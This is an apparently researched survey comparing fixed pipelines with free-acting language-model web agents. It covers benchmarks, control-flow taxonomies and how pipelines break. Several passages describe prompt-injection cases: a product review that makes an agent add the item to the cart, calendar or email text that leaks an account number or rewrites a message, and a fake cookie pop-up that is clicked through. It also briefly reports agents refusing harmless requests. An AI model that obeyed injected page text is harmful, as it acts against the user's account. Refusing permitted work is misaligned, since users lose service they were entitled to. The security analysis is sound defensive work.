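# Fixed pipelines and free-acting language-model agents on the web: predictability against flexibility

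## How a language model operates a website

A web agent is a system in which a language model reads web pages and acts on them to carry out a task that the user describes in ordinary words, such as finding an old invoice or booking a dentist appointment. Programmers have automated websites with scripts for decades, but each script fits one site and tends to break when the site changes. Developers now use language models for this work mainly because a model can handle a page that nobody prepared it for.

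A language model takes in text, and in most recent versions images, and produces text. It has no hands on the browser. Other software, which engineers often call the harness, has to show it the page and carry out whatever it writes back. Ning, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of WebAgents*, divide the work into perception, planning and execution, and describe the usual cycle with a short formula:

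aₜ = f(T, sₜ, {a₁, …, aₜ₋₁})

Here T is the user's instruction, sₜ is what the page shows at moment t, and the a's in braces are the actions taken so far. The function f, which in their account is the language model, maps these to the next action, aₜ. The harness performs that action, the site changes, and the cycle repeats with the new page.

### What the model receives

A model can receive a web page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. HTML is the page's source code, which the browser arranges into a tree of nested elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. It is complete but long, and much of it concerns layout and styling. The accessibility tree is a shorter text version that browsers build for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It lists the elements that matter for reading and using the page. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023)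 describes each entry as giving an element's role (a link, for instance), its text, and properties such as whether the keyboard can focus on it. A shop's product page is reduced to lines for the name, the price, the rating and the "Add to Cart" button. A screenshot keeps the pictures and the layout, but the model has to work out what is clickable.

Ning and colleagues point out that text versions of pages tend to be long and vary considerably between sites, while designers make pages to be viewed. Some systems therefore give the model both the text and a screenshot, with boxes drawn around the clickable elements. How much the choice of input matters depends on the task. Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 532 tedious web chores for *WebChoreArena* and judged that 451 could be solved with any of these inputs, 69 needed the accessibility tree and 12 needed a screenshot. Their sites were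 shops, forums and administration panels, which consist mostly of text.

### What the model can do

A language model operates a website through a small set of actions. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents twelve, including clicking, hovering, typing, pressing a key combination, scrolling, switching tabs and opening an address. The agent can identify an element by its position on the screen or by a number that the harness attaches to it, which lets the model choose from a list instead of working out where to click. If the page text contains the line "[1582] Add to Cart", the model writes "click [1582]" and the harness presses that button.

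A slide from ServiceNow (2024), a business software company, shows that a language model can operate a website with a simple setup. The prompt contains an instruction to enter "Enola" in a text field and press Submit, the page's code, and a short list of permitted commands. The model responds with two commands, one to fill element 14 with "Enola" and one to click element 15. Ordinary browser-automation software can run both commands.

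Some sites also offer an application programming interface (API), a set of addresses to which programs can send structured requests without loading a page. An agent can use one to ask a shop for all products below a certain price and get back a clean list. Some APIs cover much less of a site than others. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, counted 1,028 usable operations on a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab. A forum in the same test collection had 16, enough for only a third of the tasks set there, and none of the 16 allowed a user to vote or reply. On a site like that forum, the agent also needs the browser.

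### One task, step by step

Chow and colleagues also mention a shopping request that makes a good running example: "add the best-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to my cart". A person would go about it roughly like this:

1. Open the shop's website.
2. Type "noise-cancelling headphones" into the search box and press Enter.
3. Set the price filter to a maximum of $200, or skip the dearer products by eye.
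4. Sort by rating. If the shop has no such option, read the ratings on each page of results and remember the highest.
5. Open the winning product and check that it really is noise-cancelling and in stock.
6. Pick a colour, if the shop insists on one.
7. Click "Add to Cart".
8. Look in the cart to make sure it worked.

This request requires more judgement than it seems to. The user has not said whether a pair of headphones with five stars from two buyers is better than a pair with 4.8 stars from three thousand. Search results for headphones also tend to include cables and carrying cases.

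For an agent, a step is one look at the page followed by one action, so the second item on the list might take three steps: click the box, type, press Enter. The trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. Control flow is the order of operations in a run, along with which operations are possible and what decides between them. Here the order is search, filter, compare, add. "If nothing costs less than $200, tell the user and stop" is a branch in the control flow, and someone or something has to decide whether to take it.

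The pages an agent visits also contain a lot of text by strangers, such as sellers' descriptions and buyers' reviews. Prompt injection is text that someone places in such content to make the model follow their instructions instead of the user's. It is dangerous because the agent often acts inside the user's logged-in account. The agent cannot ignore everything strangers write because, as Chow and colleagues note, it cannot summarise reviews without reading them.

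### How researchers test web agents

The usual measure of an agent is its success rate, the share of tasks it completes. Partial progress earns no credit, so an agent that finds the right headphones but never presses the button that would complete the task scores zero on it.

Much of the research uses WebArena, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) that Zhou and colleagues built in 2023. They set up working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's content-management system, filled them with data from real sites, and added a map and some reference works. In each of the 812 tasks, an agent must find information, reach a certain page or change something on the site. The scoring checks results, such as whether an order exists in the shop's records, so an agent may take any route that works. The best agent of 2023, which used GPT-4, succeeded on 14.41% of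 the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

As agents improved, mistakes in the benchmark started to matter. Miyai and colleagues estimated that about 20% of tasks had ambiguous instructions or wrong answer keys. One of their examples, similar to the headphones request, was to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The answer key listed this as impossible because the shop could not sort by rating and stocked too many products, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating was marked as failing.

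In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified the instructions and repaired the checks. For their baseline agent, the repairs cut the number of correct runs marked as failures by about 11%. The new scoring also catches runs that were wrongly passed. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes a run in which the agent has to retrieve some data but only opens the page that holds it. The original scoring passed that run. The corrected version fails it because the agent must now state what kind of operation it performed and return the data in a set format. The evaluator compares this answer and a record of the traffic between browser and site with the expected result, without using a language model.

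All of this depends on the sites not changing. On a frozen copy of a shop, the best-rated headphones under $200 are the same pair every time, and the researcher can reset the cart between runs. On a live shop, one new review or a weekend sale can change the right answer. *Web$hell* (2026) describes an evaluation on public web pages that had to drop questions because the pages had gone or no longer contained the evidence for the answer. Live sites also try to block automated visitors, which Zhou and colleagues gave as one reason for building copies.

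Test copies of websites leave out some of the problems that agents meet on real ones. *WAREX*, a study from 2025, added network faults, server errors and unexpected pop-ups to three existing benchmarks, and agents' success rates dropped significantly. Testing on a fixed copy of a shop also doesn't show whether an agent would get through a real shop's login and verification.

Testing on live sites raises two further problems: agents could submit real transactions, and researchers cannot check a site's database to see whether a task succeeded. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, including purchases, reservations and job applications. A person first completes each task and identifies the one network request that would commit it, and the software captures and blocks that request during the test. A language model then judges each run from its recording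 and a recording of a person doing the same task. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the best-scoring agent in the study, which raises the suspicion that it favoured its own runs. However, human reviewers passed slightly more of that agent's runs than the judge did (34.64% against 33.33%).

### Where things stand in late 2026

Browsing on a user's behalf is now an ordinary consumer feature. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT subscribers in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists filling in online forms, apartment hunting and a visit to the motor-vehicle office among the model's uses. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model works through the screen much as a person would, so developers need not build a separate connection to every application. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. On 24 November,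 Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, announced a test of everyday delegated work on the blog of the agent software OpenClaw. Its 100 tasks go well beyond the browser and include booking venues and reconciling expenses. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 62.5% of the tasks, and that 15.7% of all attempts across twelve models failed at least one safety check.

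Scores on live websites range from nearly perfect to very poor. Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark from OSU NLP, has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. Princeton's results page lists the agent *SeeAct* at 42.33% with GPT-5, a model from August 2025. By April 2026, Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard listed Browser Use Cloud at 97.0% and OpenAI's own figure of 93.0% for GPT-5.4, though the two scores came from different automatic judges. On ClawBench, GPT-5.4 completed only 10 of 153 tasks (6.5%), and the leader completed 51. The gap is partly explained by the tasks. Zhang and colleagues classify most Online-Mind2Web tasks as looking things up, whereas every ClawBench task ends in a submission. In their tests, agents ran into anti-bot systems, refused harmless requests, or stopped just short of the final click. The harnesses also differed, so the model cannot account for the whole gap. These figures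 predate GPT-6 Astra, and such results age quickly. In *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, Zecchini (2026) warns that a scenario that failed in December may pass today, while a new model may fail somewhere else.

*WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark with 20 self-hosted applications, reports a best score of 37.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of 50 steps. The most recent WebArena Verified figures come from Chow and colleagues in November 2026, who tested three systems on 581 of the tasks, using the same three mid-range models for each. An agent that used only the browser completed 55.1% of the tasks, and one that could also use the sites' APIs completed 66.7%. A third system, in which the model wrote a complete program before touching the site, completed 77.8%. Because the models were the same, the 22.7-point difference between the lowest and highest scores comes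 from what the developers built around them.

Part of that difference comes from the interface, meaning whether the agent clicks on pages or sends requests to an API. But the second and third systems had the same information about the sites' APIs and differed in control flow, and they finished 11.1 points apart. The shop receives the same request to add headphones to a cart whether a model chose that action or a programmer wrote it in advance. In the formula at the start, f was the model, which picked every action, but a developer can instead use ordinary code for f and call the model only where something needs reading or judging. Should the developer's code or the model decide the next step?

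## Who chooses the next step: defining the two designs

In *Building effective agents*, published by Anthropic in December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang call the two designs workflows and agents. In a workflow, "predefined code paths" coordinate the models and tools, while in an agent the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the clear definition in a blog post of the same title. His complaint about the word "agent" was that it has many meanings and most people who use it assume everyone shares theirs.

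A fixed pipeline is a workflow in Anthropic's sense. For the headphones request, it could be as short as this:

```
results = search("noise-cancelling headphones", max_price=200)
best = highest_rated(results)
if best is None: tell_user("Nothing costs less than $200")
else: add_to_cart(best)
```

A developer has written the search and cart functions for this shop, and the second line may contain a call to a model that weeds out cables and carrying cases. A free-acting agent is what Anthropic simply calls an agent. It usually runs a ReAct loop (short for "reasoning and acting"), which contains nothing about headphones or shops:

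```
while not done:
    page = look_at_page()
    action = model(task, history, page)
    perform(action)
```

Schluntz and Zhang describe five patterns for workflows:

- Prompt chaining puts model calls in a row, so that each works on the output of the one before, and code can check the results in between.
- Routing sorts an input into a category and passes it to the steps that the developer wrote for that category.
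- Parallelization runs several model calls at once, either on different parts of a task or on the same task so that code can count votes.
- In orchestrator-workers, a central model splits up the task, hands the pieces to other model calls and combines what they return.
- In evaluator-optimizer, one model call writes a response and another criticises it, in a loop.

Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest thing that works, which is often a single well-prepared model call. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that need predictable, consistent results. Agents suit open-ended problems where the developer can't predict the number of steps or specify a path in advance, but has some trust in the model's decisions. Agents also cost more and their errors can compound, so Anthropic recommends extensive testing in a sandbox. This advice comes from building agents and working with dozens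 of customer teams, not from an experiment comparing the two designs.

Anthropic classifies orchestrator-workers as a workflow, but this design already blurs the distinction between workflows and agents. The developer's code guarantees that a central model will split the task and later combine the results, but the subtasks "aren't pre-defined", and the orchestrator determines them from the input. If the workers can only return text, this makes little difference to what happens on a website. If they can click and submit, the orchestrator is choosing the actions, and the label "workflow" obscures that. Evaluator-optimizer has a milder version of the problem. In Anthropic's example of a search task, the evaluator decides whether another round of searching is worthwhile, so a model sets the length of the run.

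"Workflow" can now also mean a program that a model writes for the task at hand, with a free-acting agent in every step. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes these "dynamic workflows" in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Claude writes a script, and ordinary software runs the script, which can start many agents at once. Anthropic's documentation for the tool describes the difference from an ordinary session as "who holds the plan". The script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, whereas in an ordinary session Claude decides turn by turn what to do next. Each agent that the script starts still chooses its own actions.

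### The interface is a separate choice

Chow and colleagues distinguish a system's interface from its control flow. The interface (screen, page code or API) determines how the system expresses an action, and the control flow determines when and how it selects one. Every combination of the two exists, so an agent can send requests to an API and a pipeline can click on pages like a person.

SeeClick, an example from Ning and colleagues of an agent that works through the screen, is free-acting because it predicts each next action from a screenshot alone. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also works through the screen, but its planning model writes a complete program with branches before any model processes a screenshot. While the program runs, a second model uses screenshots to determine details such as whether a cookie banner is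 visible and where to click.

In *Skim*, Wong, Nath and colleagues (2026) wrote nine fixed programs by hand to look things up on known sites. Each program builds the page's address from a template, downloads the HTML, cuts it down to the part where that site puts the answer, and has a small model read the answer out. The free-acting counterpart is the baseline browsing agent in *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which reads the accessibility tree and decides on one browser action at a time.

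Song and colleagues also built a free-acting agent that reads a site's API documentation and writes its own requests. Chow and colleagues' system is the fixed version, in which a model writes the whole program of API calls before the run.

Song and colleagues' results show how much the interface alone matters. One task was to count a user's contributions to a software project. The browsing agent logged in, found the project, scrolled through the list until its 15 steps ran out, and answered zero. The API agent solved it with three lines of code. Across WebArena, the browsing agent succeeded on 14.8% of tasks, the API agent on 29.2%, and a hybrid that could pick either interface at each step on 38.9%. These scores are from 2024 and are low by today's standards. The model chose every step in all three agents, so the control flow can't explain the gap between them.

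But an API doesn't restrain a free-acting agent. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks for a summary of product reviews. The agent calls the API's function for fetching reviews. One of the reviews contains an instruction to buy the product, and the agent calls the function that adds it to the cart. Both calls are valid, but the model chose the second after reading a stranger's text.

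The two choices do affect each other in one respect. "Add this product to the cart" means the same thing on every page, whereas "click at this point on the screen" might log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement. If a page misleads the model that finds the buttons in Foerster and colleagues' system, the program still makes the planned click, but the click has a different effect. It is therefore safer to judge whether a system's operations are fixed by their effects, such as placing an order, than by the clicks.

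### What may page content change?

Some companies prefer a scale to Anthropic's two categories. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation describes a range from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything" and encourages developers to choose a point on it for each step. Hugging Face's *What are agents?* gives a model no stars if its output has no effect on the program's flow, one if it chooses between if/else branches, two if it picks functions or decides whether to continue, and three if it writes its own code.

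These scales measure how much the model decides. On the web, when the model decides matters at least as much, because a decision made before any page is open can't depend on what strangers have written there. Suppose a model writes the four-line headphones program above and a simple interpreter then runs it. The model has written its own code, which earns three stars on Hugging Face's scale, but no product page can add a step to the run.

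A more exact test is therefore what the content of a page is allowed to change during a run. The table lists the possible answers from least to most freedom, and each row includes the freedoms in the rows above it.

| Page content may change | In the headphones task |
|---|---|
| Values | Which product goes into the cart |
| The choice among pre-written branches | Whether the run ends with a product in the cart or a message that nothing is cheap enough |
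| The order of steps | Whether the system reads reviews before or after filtering by price, and whether it goes back to search again |
| The set of operations | Whether the system signs up for a newsletter to get a discount code |
| The goal | Whether the system is still trying to buy headphones |

A fixed pipeline lets web pages change values and select branches. If pages can also change the order of steps, the system is a free-acting agent. Foerster and colleagues make the same distinction in their definition of control-flow integrity, which requires that the planner alone determine which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Piet and colleagues likewise let content fill in parameters and decide branches, but not add actions, select new tools, trigger replanning or rewrite the user's objective.

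An attacker who controls only the values in a plan can still do damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant asked to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email a known address. Someone who plants text in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a third call, but can rewrite the whole message. Similarly, a seller in an online shop can write a product description that gets the wrong headphones into the cart. Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation, and use the term control-flow hijacking only for attacks that make the agent do something outside the task.

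"May" refers to what the design allows. A free-acting agent that reads "ignore the budget" in a review will often carry on as before, but only the model's judgement keeps it from obeying. The last two rows of the table are therefore hard to distinguish in practice. A user can deliberately let someone else set the goal, as in Chow and colleagues' example of a request to find the boss's email and do whatever it says. But an agent that can perform any operation in the browser could also pursue a stranger's goal by accident.

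A fixed pipeline limits which operations may follow which, and a ReAct loop does not. Anyone who reads the headphones program before it runs can list the possible orders, and can see that nothing follows adding to the cart. In a ReAct loop, any action may follow any other. The test needs this distinction because a ReAct loop is also a program written in advance, and one could describe it as a pre-written choice among WebArena's twelve browser actions, repeated until done. If that counted as choosing among branches, every agent would be a fixed pipeline. A fixed pipeline can still contain a loop. For example, it can turn to the next page of results until there are no more, and the shop's stock then affects how many times it does this but not what it does.

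*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a more formal reason to care whether a plan exists before the run. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan under the same controls, but whose model never obeys anything it reads in untrusted content. The agent counts as secure if it can leak only what the twin can also leak. For example, a user might tell an assistant to send a calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The assistant still counts as secure if an attacker tricks it into sending the calendar, because the attacker could have got the same information by requesting a meeting. Dongol leaves out agents whose model chooses every call. These agents have no plan before they read the first untrusted page, so there is no twin to compare them with.

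### Hard cases

A system that runs its stages in a fixed order, with a model in each stage, can belong to either design. If each model only turns text into other text, page content can change only the values passed between stages, so the system is a fixed pipeline. But Microsoft also describes workflows whose steps are agents with tools. An agent with full use of a browser could press "Buy now" during the "compare products" stage, despite the fixed order.

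Even a very short plan can have this problem. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her the summary, without fetching any web page. However, the model that reads the email has a tool for fetching pages, so instructions in the email can make it request an attacker's web address with the account number attached. The system can prevent this leak by removing the tool when it opens the email. Classifying a staged system therefore requires checking which tools the model has in each stage.

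MindAct is the reverse case, a fixed procedure inside an open loop. As Ning and colleagues describe it, a small model works with a larger one to cut down a long page and predict which element to use and what to do with it. Code fixes those two stages, but they repeat for every action and the page influences what each action will be, so MindAct is a free-acting agent.

An agent can write a plan before it acts and still be free-acting. The agent in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026), for example, writes a numbered plan before its first action. At every step, the prompt includes the plan and the current page, and the model uses both to choose the next action. The model doesn't have to follow the plan, so the page can still change which operations it performs and in what order. Piet and colleagues raise the same objection to any high-level plan that a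 model carries out by reading the live page.

A program that calls a model only to classify text is still a fixed pipeline, however capable the model is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a system that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could achieve the same by supplying a real one. How much harm an attacker can do depends on what the program's branches do. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement. Their program followed a sensible branch for dismissing cookie pop-ups and clicked through to the attacker's site.

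A free-acting agent that needs human approval is still a free-acting agent rather than a pipeline, because the model proposes each action after reading the page and the person can only accept or refuse. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list confirmation as good practice for every agent, separately from their six design patterns, and warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Microsoft distinguishes between approval for particular tools, which is requested whenever the model picks one of them, and gates that a developer places at set points in a workflow.

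*LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes a design that is harder to classify. Developers write the control flow in ordinary code and call the model only for steps that need reasoning. But when the model judges that a task needs more work, it can invoke another function that makes its own model calls, so the chain of calls is not fixed before the run. On a website, the pages the model reads could then determine which functions run and in what order. By the test above, that makes the system a free-acting agent with a limited set of operations. Its designers might object, since the program enforces every rule they put into it. An orchestrator-workers system is also a free-acting agent by this test if the orchestrator chooses its subtasks after reading web pages.

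### Web agents as search algorithms

Shahnovsky and Dror classify web agents differently, by matching them with classic search algorithms. They treat a website as a graph in which each state is a page in a certain condition and each action leads to another state. The agent has to find a path from the starting state to a state that satisfies the user.

Breadth-first search tries every action available at the start, then every action available from each resulting state, and so on. Shahnovsky and Dror compare this with step-by-step agents, such as those that run a ReAct loop, which consider the actions possible on the current page and look only one action ahead.

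Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before trying another. It corresponds to an agent that writes a full sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ before the run and then follows it. If a page differs from what the plan assumed, the run fails or the agent has to make a new plan.

Best-first search keeps a list of states it has discovered but not yet explored, called the frontier, and always continues from the most promising one. Tree-search agents do this with a value function V, which gives each state s a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be the goal. The next state to explore is

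s* = arg max V(s), for s in the frontier.

Some agents run best-first search, so that comparison is nearly literal. The comparison with breadth-first search is much looser, because a step-by-step agent does not expand every alternative. Wong and colleagues found more than 212 links, buttons and form fields on the median page that agents visited. If each led somewhere different, breadth-first search would have to open 212 pages to look one action ahead and about 45,000 to look two ahead. The step-by-step agent opens one page per action. Its model compares some alternatives, picks one and discards the rest, which computer scientists would normally call greedy search.

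The difference matters because breadth-first search always finds a shortest path if one exists. A step-by-step agent has no such guarantee, since one bad click can take it somewhere it never gets back from. The comparison with depth-first search is also imperfect, because depth-first search backs up from a dead end to try another branch, while a single list of planned actions has no other branches to try.

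The taxonomy classifies agents by how far ahead they plan, rather than by who sets the control flow. A tree-search agent looks further ahead than a step-by-step agent, but page content can change just as much of what it does. Only a full-plan agent that cannot depart from its plan would be a fixed pipeline. Shahnovsky and Dror knew of no established web agent that worked strictly this way, so they built one. It completed slightly fewer WebArena tasks than the step-by-step agent they compared it with. But its plan is only text in a prompt, so the agent can still depart from it. Foerster and colleagues' screen-reading programs, which appeared two months earlier, come much closer to a fixed pipeline.

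## Fixed pipelines: how they work and where they break

The simplest fixed pipeline for a website is a browser script, which needs no language model. A programmer writes commands such as "type this in the search box" and "press that button", and a software library such as Selenium carries them out in a browser. Each command needs a locator, a short expression that identifies one element on the page. A locator can use an ID that the site's developers gave the element, or an XPath, which is a route through the page's tree of elements, such as "first box, third list, second link".

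Programs that copy data from pages rely on similar rules. Researchers have built systems, called wrappers, that learn these rules from example pages instead of needing them written by hand. *Co-Scraper* (2026) lists five such systems and notes that even a small change to a page, such as a new element or a renamed attribute, can invalidate their rules. A rule for extracting a price, for example, records only where the price was on the example pages, not what a price is, so the program can't find the price once a redesign moves it.

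### The modular systems of 2023

A language model can recognise a price wherever it appears on a page, but in 2023 a whole web page was too long or too expensive for most models to read. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, whose pages averaged 1,135 elements. The paper also introduced MindAct, the two-stage agent mentioned earlier. A small model shortlists 50 elements, and a larger one chooses among them in rounds of multiple-choice questions.

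*A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (Gur, Furuta and colleagues, 2023) divides the work differently, between two models. One plans the next small step and picks out the relevant parts of the page, and a much larger one writes a few lines of code to carry out the step. In tests of 20 instructions on each of three live sites, WebAgent completed 65% on a real-estate site, 70% on a social-media site and 80% on a map site, while the larger model alone completed between 10% and 20%.

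Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023), in *SteP*, wrote 14 "policies", each a prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of subtask. A policy can call any other policy, including itself. To find all of a user's contributions on a code-hosting site, for example, the list-searching policy goes through the projects and calls itself to find the contributions in each one. SteP completed 33.5% of WebArena tasks, compared with 14.9% for the best earlier agent that used GPT-4. With the instructions in one long prompt instead, it completed 23%.

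| System | Module | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | Filter | The task, the actions so far and each element on the page | The 50 elements with the highest scores |
| MindAct | Chooser | The task, the actions so far and up to five of those elements at a time | One element and what to do with it, or "none" |
| WebAgent | Planner and summariser | The user's instruction, the earlier steps and the page's HTML | The next step, such as "type in 7500 into max rent", and the relevant pieces of HTML |
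| WebAgent | Code writer | That step, those pieces and some general examples | A short Python program, which Selenium runs |
| SteP | Each policy | The current page and the policy's own history | An action, a call to another policy, or an answer to the policy that called it |

WebAgent and SteP, like MindAct, are free-acting agents with fixed procedures inside. WebAgent repeats its stages for every new page, and SteP's policies choose at run time which policy to call next. In all three, as in a fixed pipeline, a module can only work with what the previous one passes on.

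### A pipeline from start to finish

The nine programs that Wong and colleagues wrote by hand are fixed pipelines in the strict sense. The tasks come from WebVoyager, a benchmark on 15 live websites, and every program follows the same four steps. For the headphones, they would go like this:

1. **Fill in the address.** Many shops put the search words, filters and sort order into the address of the results page. On Amazon, a request for the cheapest blue headphones under $100 becomes an address with the words "blue headphones", a price range of 0 to 10,000 cents and a code for sorting by price. The program for the running example would fill in "noise-cancelling headphones", 20,000 cents and, if the shop has one, a code for sorting by rating. A single address replaces all the typing and clicking.
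2. **Fetch the page.** The program requests the page directly, without opening a browser. This is enough when the shop's server sends the complete product list. On other sites, scripts build the list inside the browser, and a direct request returns an almost empty page. Wong and colleagues found that direct requests could supply everything needed for 55.8% of the tasks they examined.
3. **Cut the page down.** Code keeps the region where this shop lists its products, with their names, prices and ratings. It throws away the menus, advertisements and recommendations.
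4. **Extract the answer.** A small model reads what is left and returns the best-rated pair.

The third step makes the fourth one possible. In a separate extraction test, the small model (Qwen2.5-14B) was right 42.7% of the time on trimmed pages and 26.1% on full ones. Trimming made little difference for the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 45.7% on trimmed pages and 45.0% on full ones.

The nine programs took 66.7% to 94.9% less time than an ordinary ReAct agent and cost 17.7 to 100.7 times less, with no loss of accuracy. Much of the saving comes from navigation between pages, which Wong and colleagues found took up two-thirds of the agent's steps in the median task.

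Unlike the agent, the programs use a cheaper model and skip the browser, so we can't attribute all the savings to their fixed steps. But when Wong and colleagues put the small model and direct requests into an ordinary ReAct loop, without the fixed steps, average task success fell by 60%. The small model had to choose among hundreds of links and buttons, and one wrong choice could make the rest of the task fail.

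The test also covered only nine tasks, so one more failure would have lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. The finding that accuracy didn't fall is therefore less well supported than the gains in speed and cost. The researchers chose the tasks and then wrote a program for each, and the running costs don't include their time. When they automated the approach in a system called Skim, only 12.6% to 45.3% of tasks finished on the fast path. The programs also only look things up. One of them could name the best headphones, but adding them to the cart would change something on the site, and the program might do it wrongly.

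### When the page changes

A shop can redesign its results page without changing any products or prices. The third step then keeps the wrong region or finds nothing. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026), a benchmark for extracting information from live pages, shows a page from the DPLA, an online library, as it looked in January 2018 and in November 2025. The layout is different, although the benchmark only tests the extraction of information that stayed the same.

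*Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) gives the most detailed count of such breakages. Kluge and Stocco took archived front pages of 30 popular websites at four-month intervals between 2018 and 2023 and matched elements by hand across the versions. They collected 10,376 pairs, each showing one element before and after a four-month gap. In 2,694 pairs, the element's full XPath no longer worked but another locator did. In 2,011 pairs (19%), every locator they tested had broken. Scripts that relied on full XPaths alone would have failed to locate 45% of these elements after four months.

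Results varied widely between sites. In 3 of 558 pairs from the US Postal Service, every locator broke, compared with 120 of 262 from the weather site AccuWeather. Amazon was close to the average, with 97 of 506. Suppose a headphones script needs five elements from a page like Amazon's. If each broke independently at Amazon's rate, the chance that all five survived four months would be about 0.81⁵, or 35%. The real chance is probably higher, because a redesign breaks many elements at once and the site may then stay unchanged for a year.

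These figures may be too high or too low for pipelines in general. Front pages may change more often than the search and product pages that a pipeline uses, but Kluge and Stocco could count only elements that still existed after the gap. Of the 933 elements they started with, 547 were present in every version.

A more recent figure is much lower. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) uses Python programs to read current answers from live websites. About 5% of the programs needed repair during the evaluation because a site had changed. But the evaluation was probably much shorter than four months, and the figure includes only failures that the software detected.

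Such measurements are rare because they take so long. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that websites change over long periods, so researchers would have to repeat the same experiment many times and also deal with the usual problems of testing on live sites.

Addresses may be more durable than page elements. Wong and colleagues argue that a shop's products change all the time but its search addresses rarely do, because they serve the site's basic purpose. If so, the first step of their programs should keep working longer than the third. Kluge and Stocco's figures can't be used to check this, because the two tracked elements and not addresses.

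### Cases the developer did not foresee

A pipeline can also fail on a page that has not changed. The four-line headphones program handles the case where nothing costs less than $200, but not a shop that requires buyers to choose a colour. The program presses "Add to Cart", the page displays a request for a colour, and the run ends with an empty cart. Unless the developer added a check of the cart, the program may still report success. A free-acting agent would at least see the request when it next looked at the page.

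The developer can add a branch for colours, another for sizes, and another for products that the shop won't deliver to the user's address. Each branch makes the program longer and adds another case to test. Foerster and colleagues' system, described earlier, has a model write such branches for the task at hand, but the model, like the developer, has to predict which cases will come up.

A pipeline can have a branch for every case and still divide the task wrongly. Suppose the developer wrote "find the best-rated pair, then check that it costs less than $200". If the best-rated pair costs $350, the program reports that nothing is cheap enough, even though the shop has an excellent pair for $180. Both steps worked as the developer intended, but the price check should have come first.

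Dividing the task was also the hard part for WebAgent. Gur and colleagues attributed 70% of its failures on the real-estate site to planning, 20% to code and 10% to selecting HTML. These percentages are rough, because only seven of the 20 runs failed. WebAgent's planner was a model that chose one step at a time. In a fixed pipeline, a developer can test the division of the task before anyone uses it, but a mistake in it affects every request.

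A step can also pass on too little information. If the search step returns names, prices and ratings but not the number of reviews, the comparison step can't tell whether a five-star rating comes from two buyers or three thousand. Sodhi and colleagues describe a worse case in SteP. A policy that receives too little information can't complete its subtask and doesn't report what is missing to the policy that called it, which can create an endless loop.

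Finally, fixed pipelines can't handle tasks or sites for which nobody has written a program. SteP's 14 policies covered at least 50 of the 170 kinds of task in WebArena, and most of its gains came on the shop and the forum, where the policies covered a larger share. Writing more policies takes someone who knows the site and can spot which subtasks recur. A program built on one shop's address template and page layout is of no use at another shop. Models transfer better to new sites, but they lose some accuracy. MindAct's best version got 52.0% of individual steps right on sites it had trained on and 38.9% on new ones.

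### Errors that pass from stage to stage

Suppose the pipeline first removes every product whose title doesn't contain "noise-cancelling". The best pair in the shop is listed as "ANC", a common abbreviation for active noise cancelling, so the filter discards it. The remaining steps never receive that pair, so they compare prices and ratings correctly but return the second-best one.

MindAct had this problem in a form that researchers could measure. Deng and colleagues report that the right element was among the filter's 50 choices 88.9% of the time for new tasks on familiar sites, and about 85% of the time on unfamiliar ones. This sounds respectable, but the average task needed 7.3 actions. If misses were independent and the second model never made a mistake, the share of average-length tasks completed would be at most

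0.889^7.3 ≈ 0.42.

The second model made mistakes, and no version of MindAct completed more than 7.1% of whole tasks. *Mind2Web* scores a task as failed if any step is wrong, even when a person could have recovered from the mistake.

*Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports that the filter significantly reduced performance, and gives results with and without it. The filter existed because pages were too long to process affordably, but this constraint has eased as models have improved.

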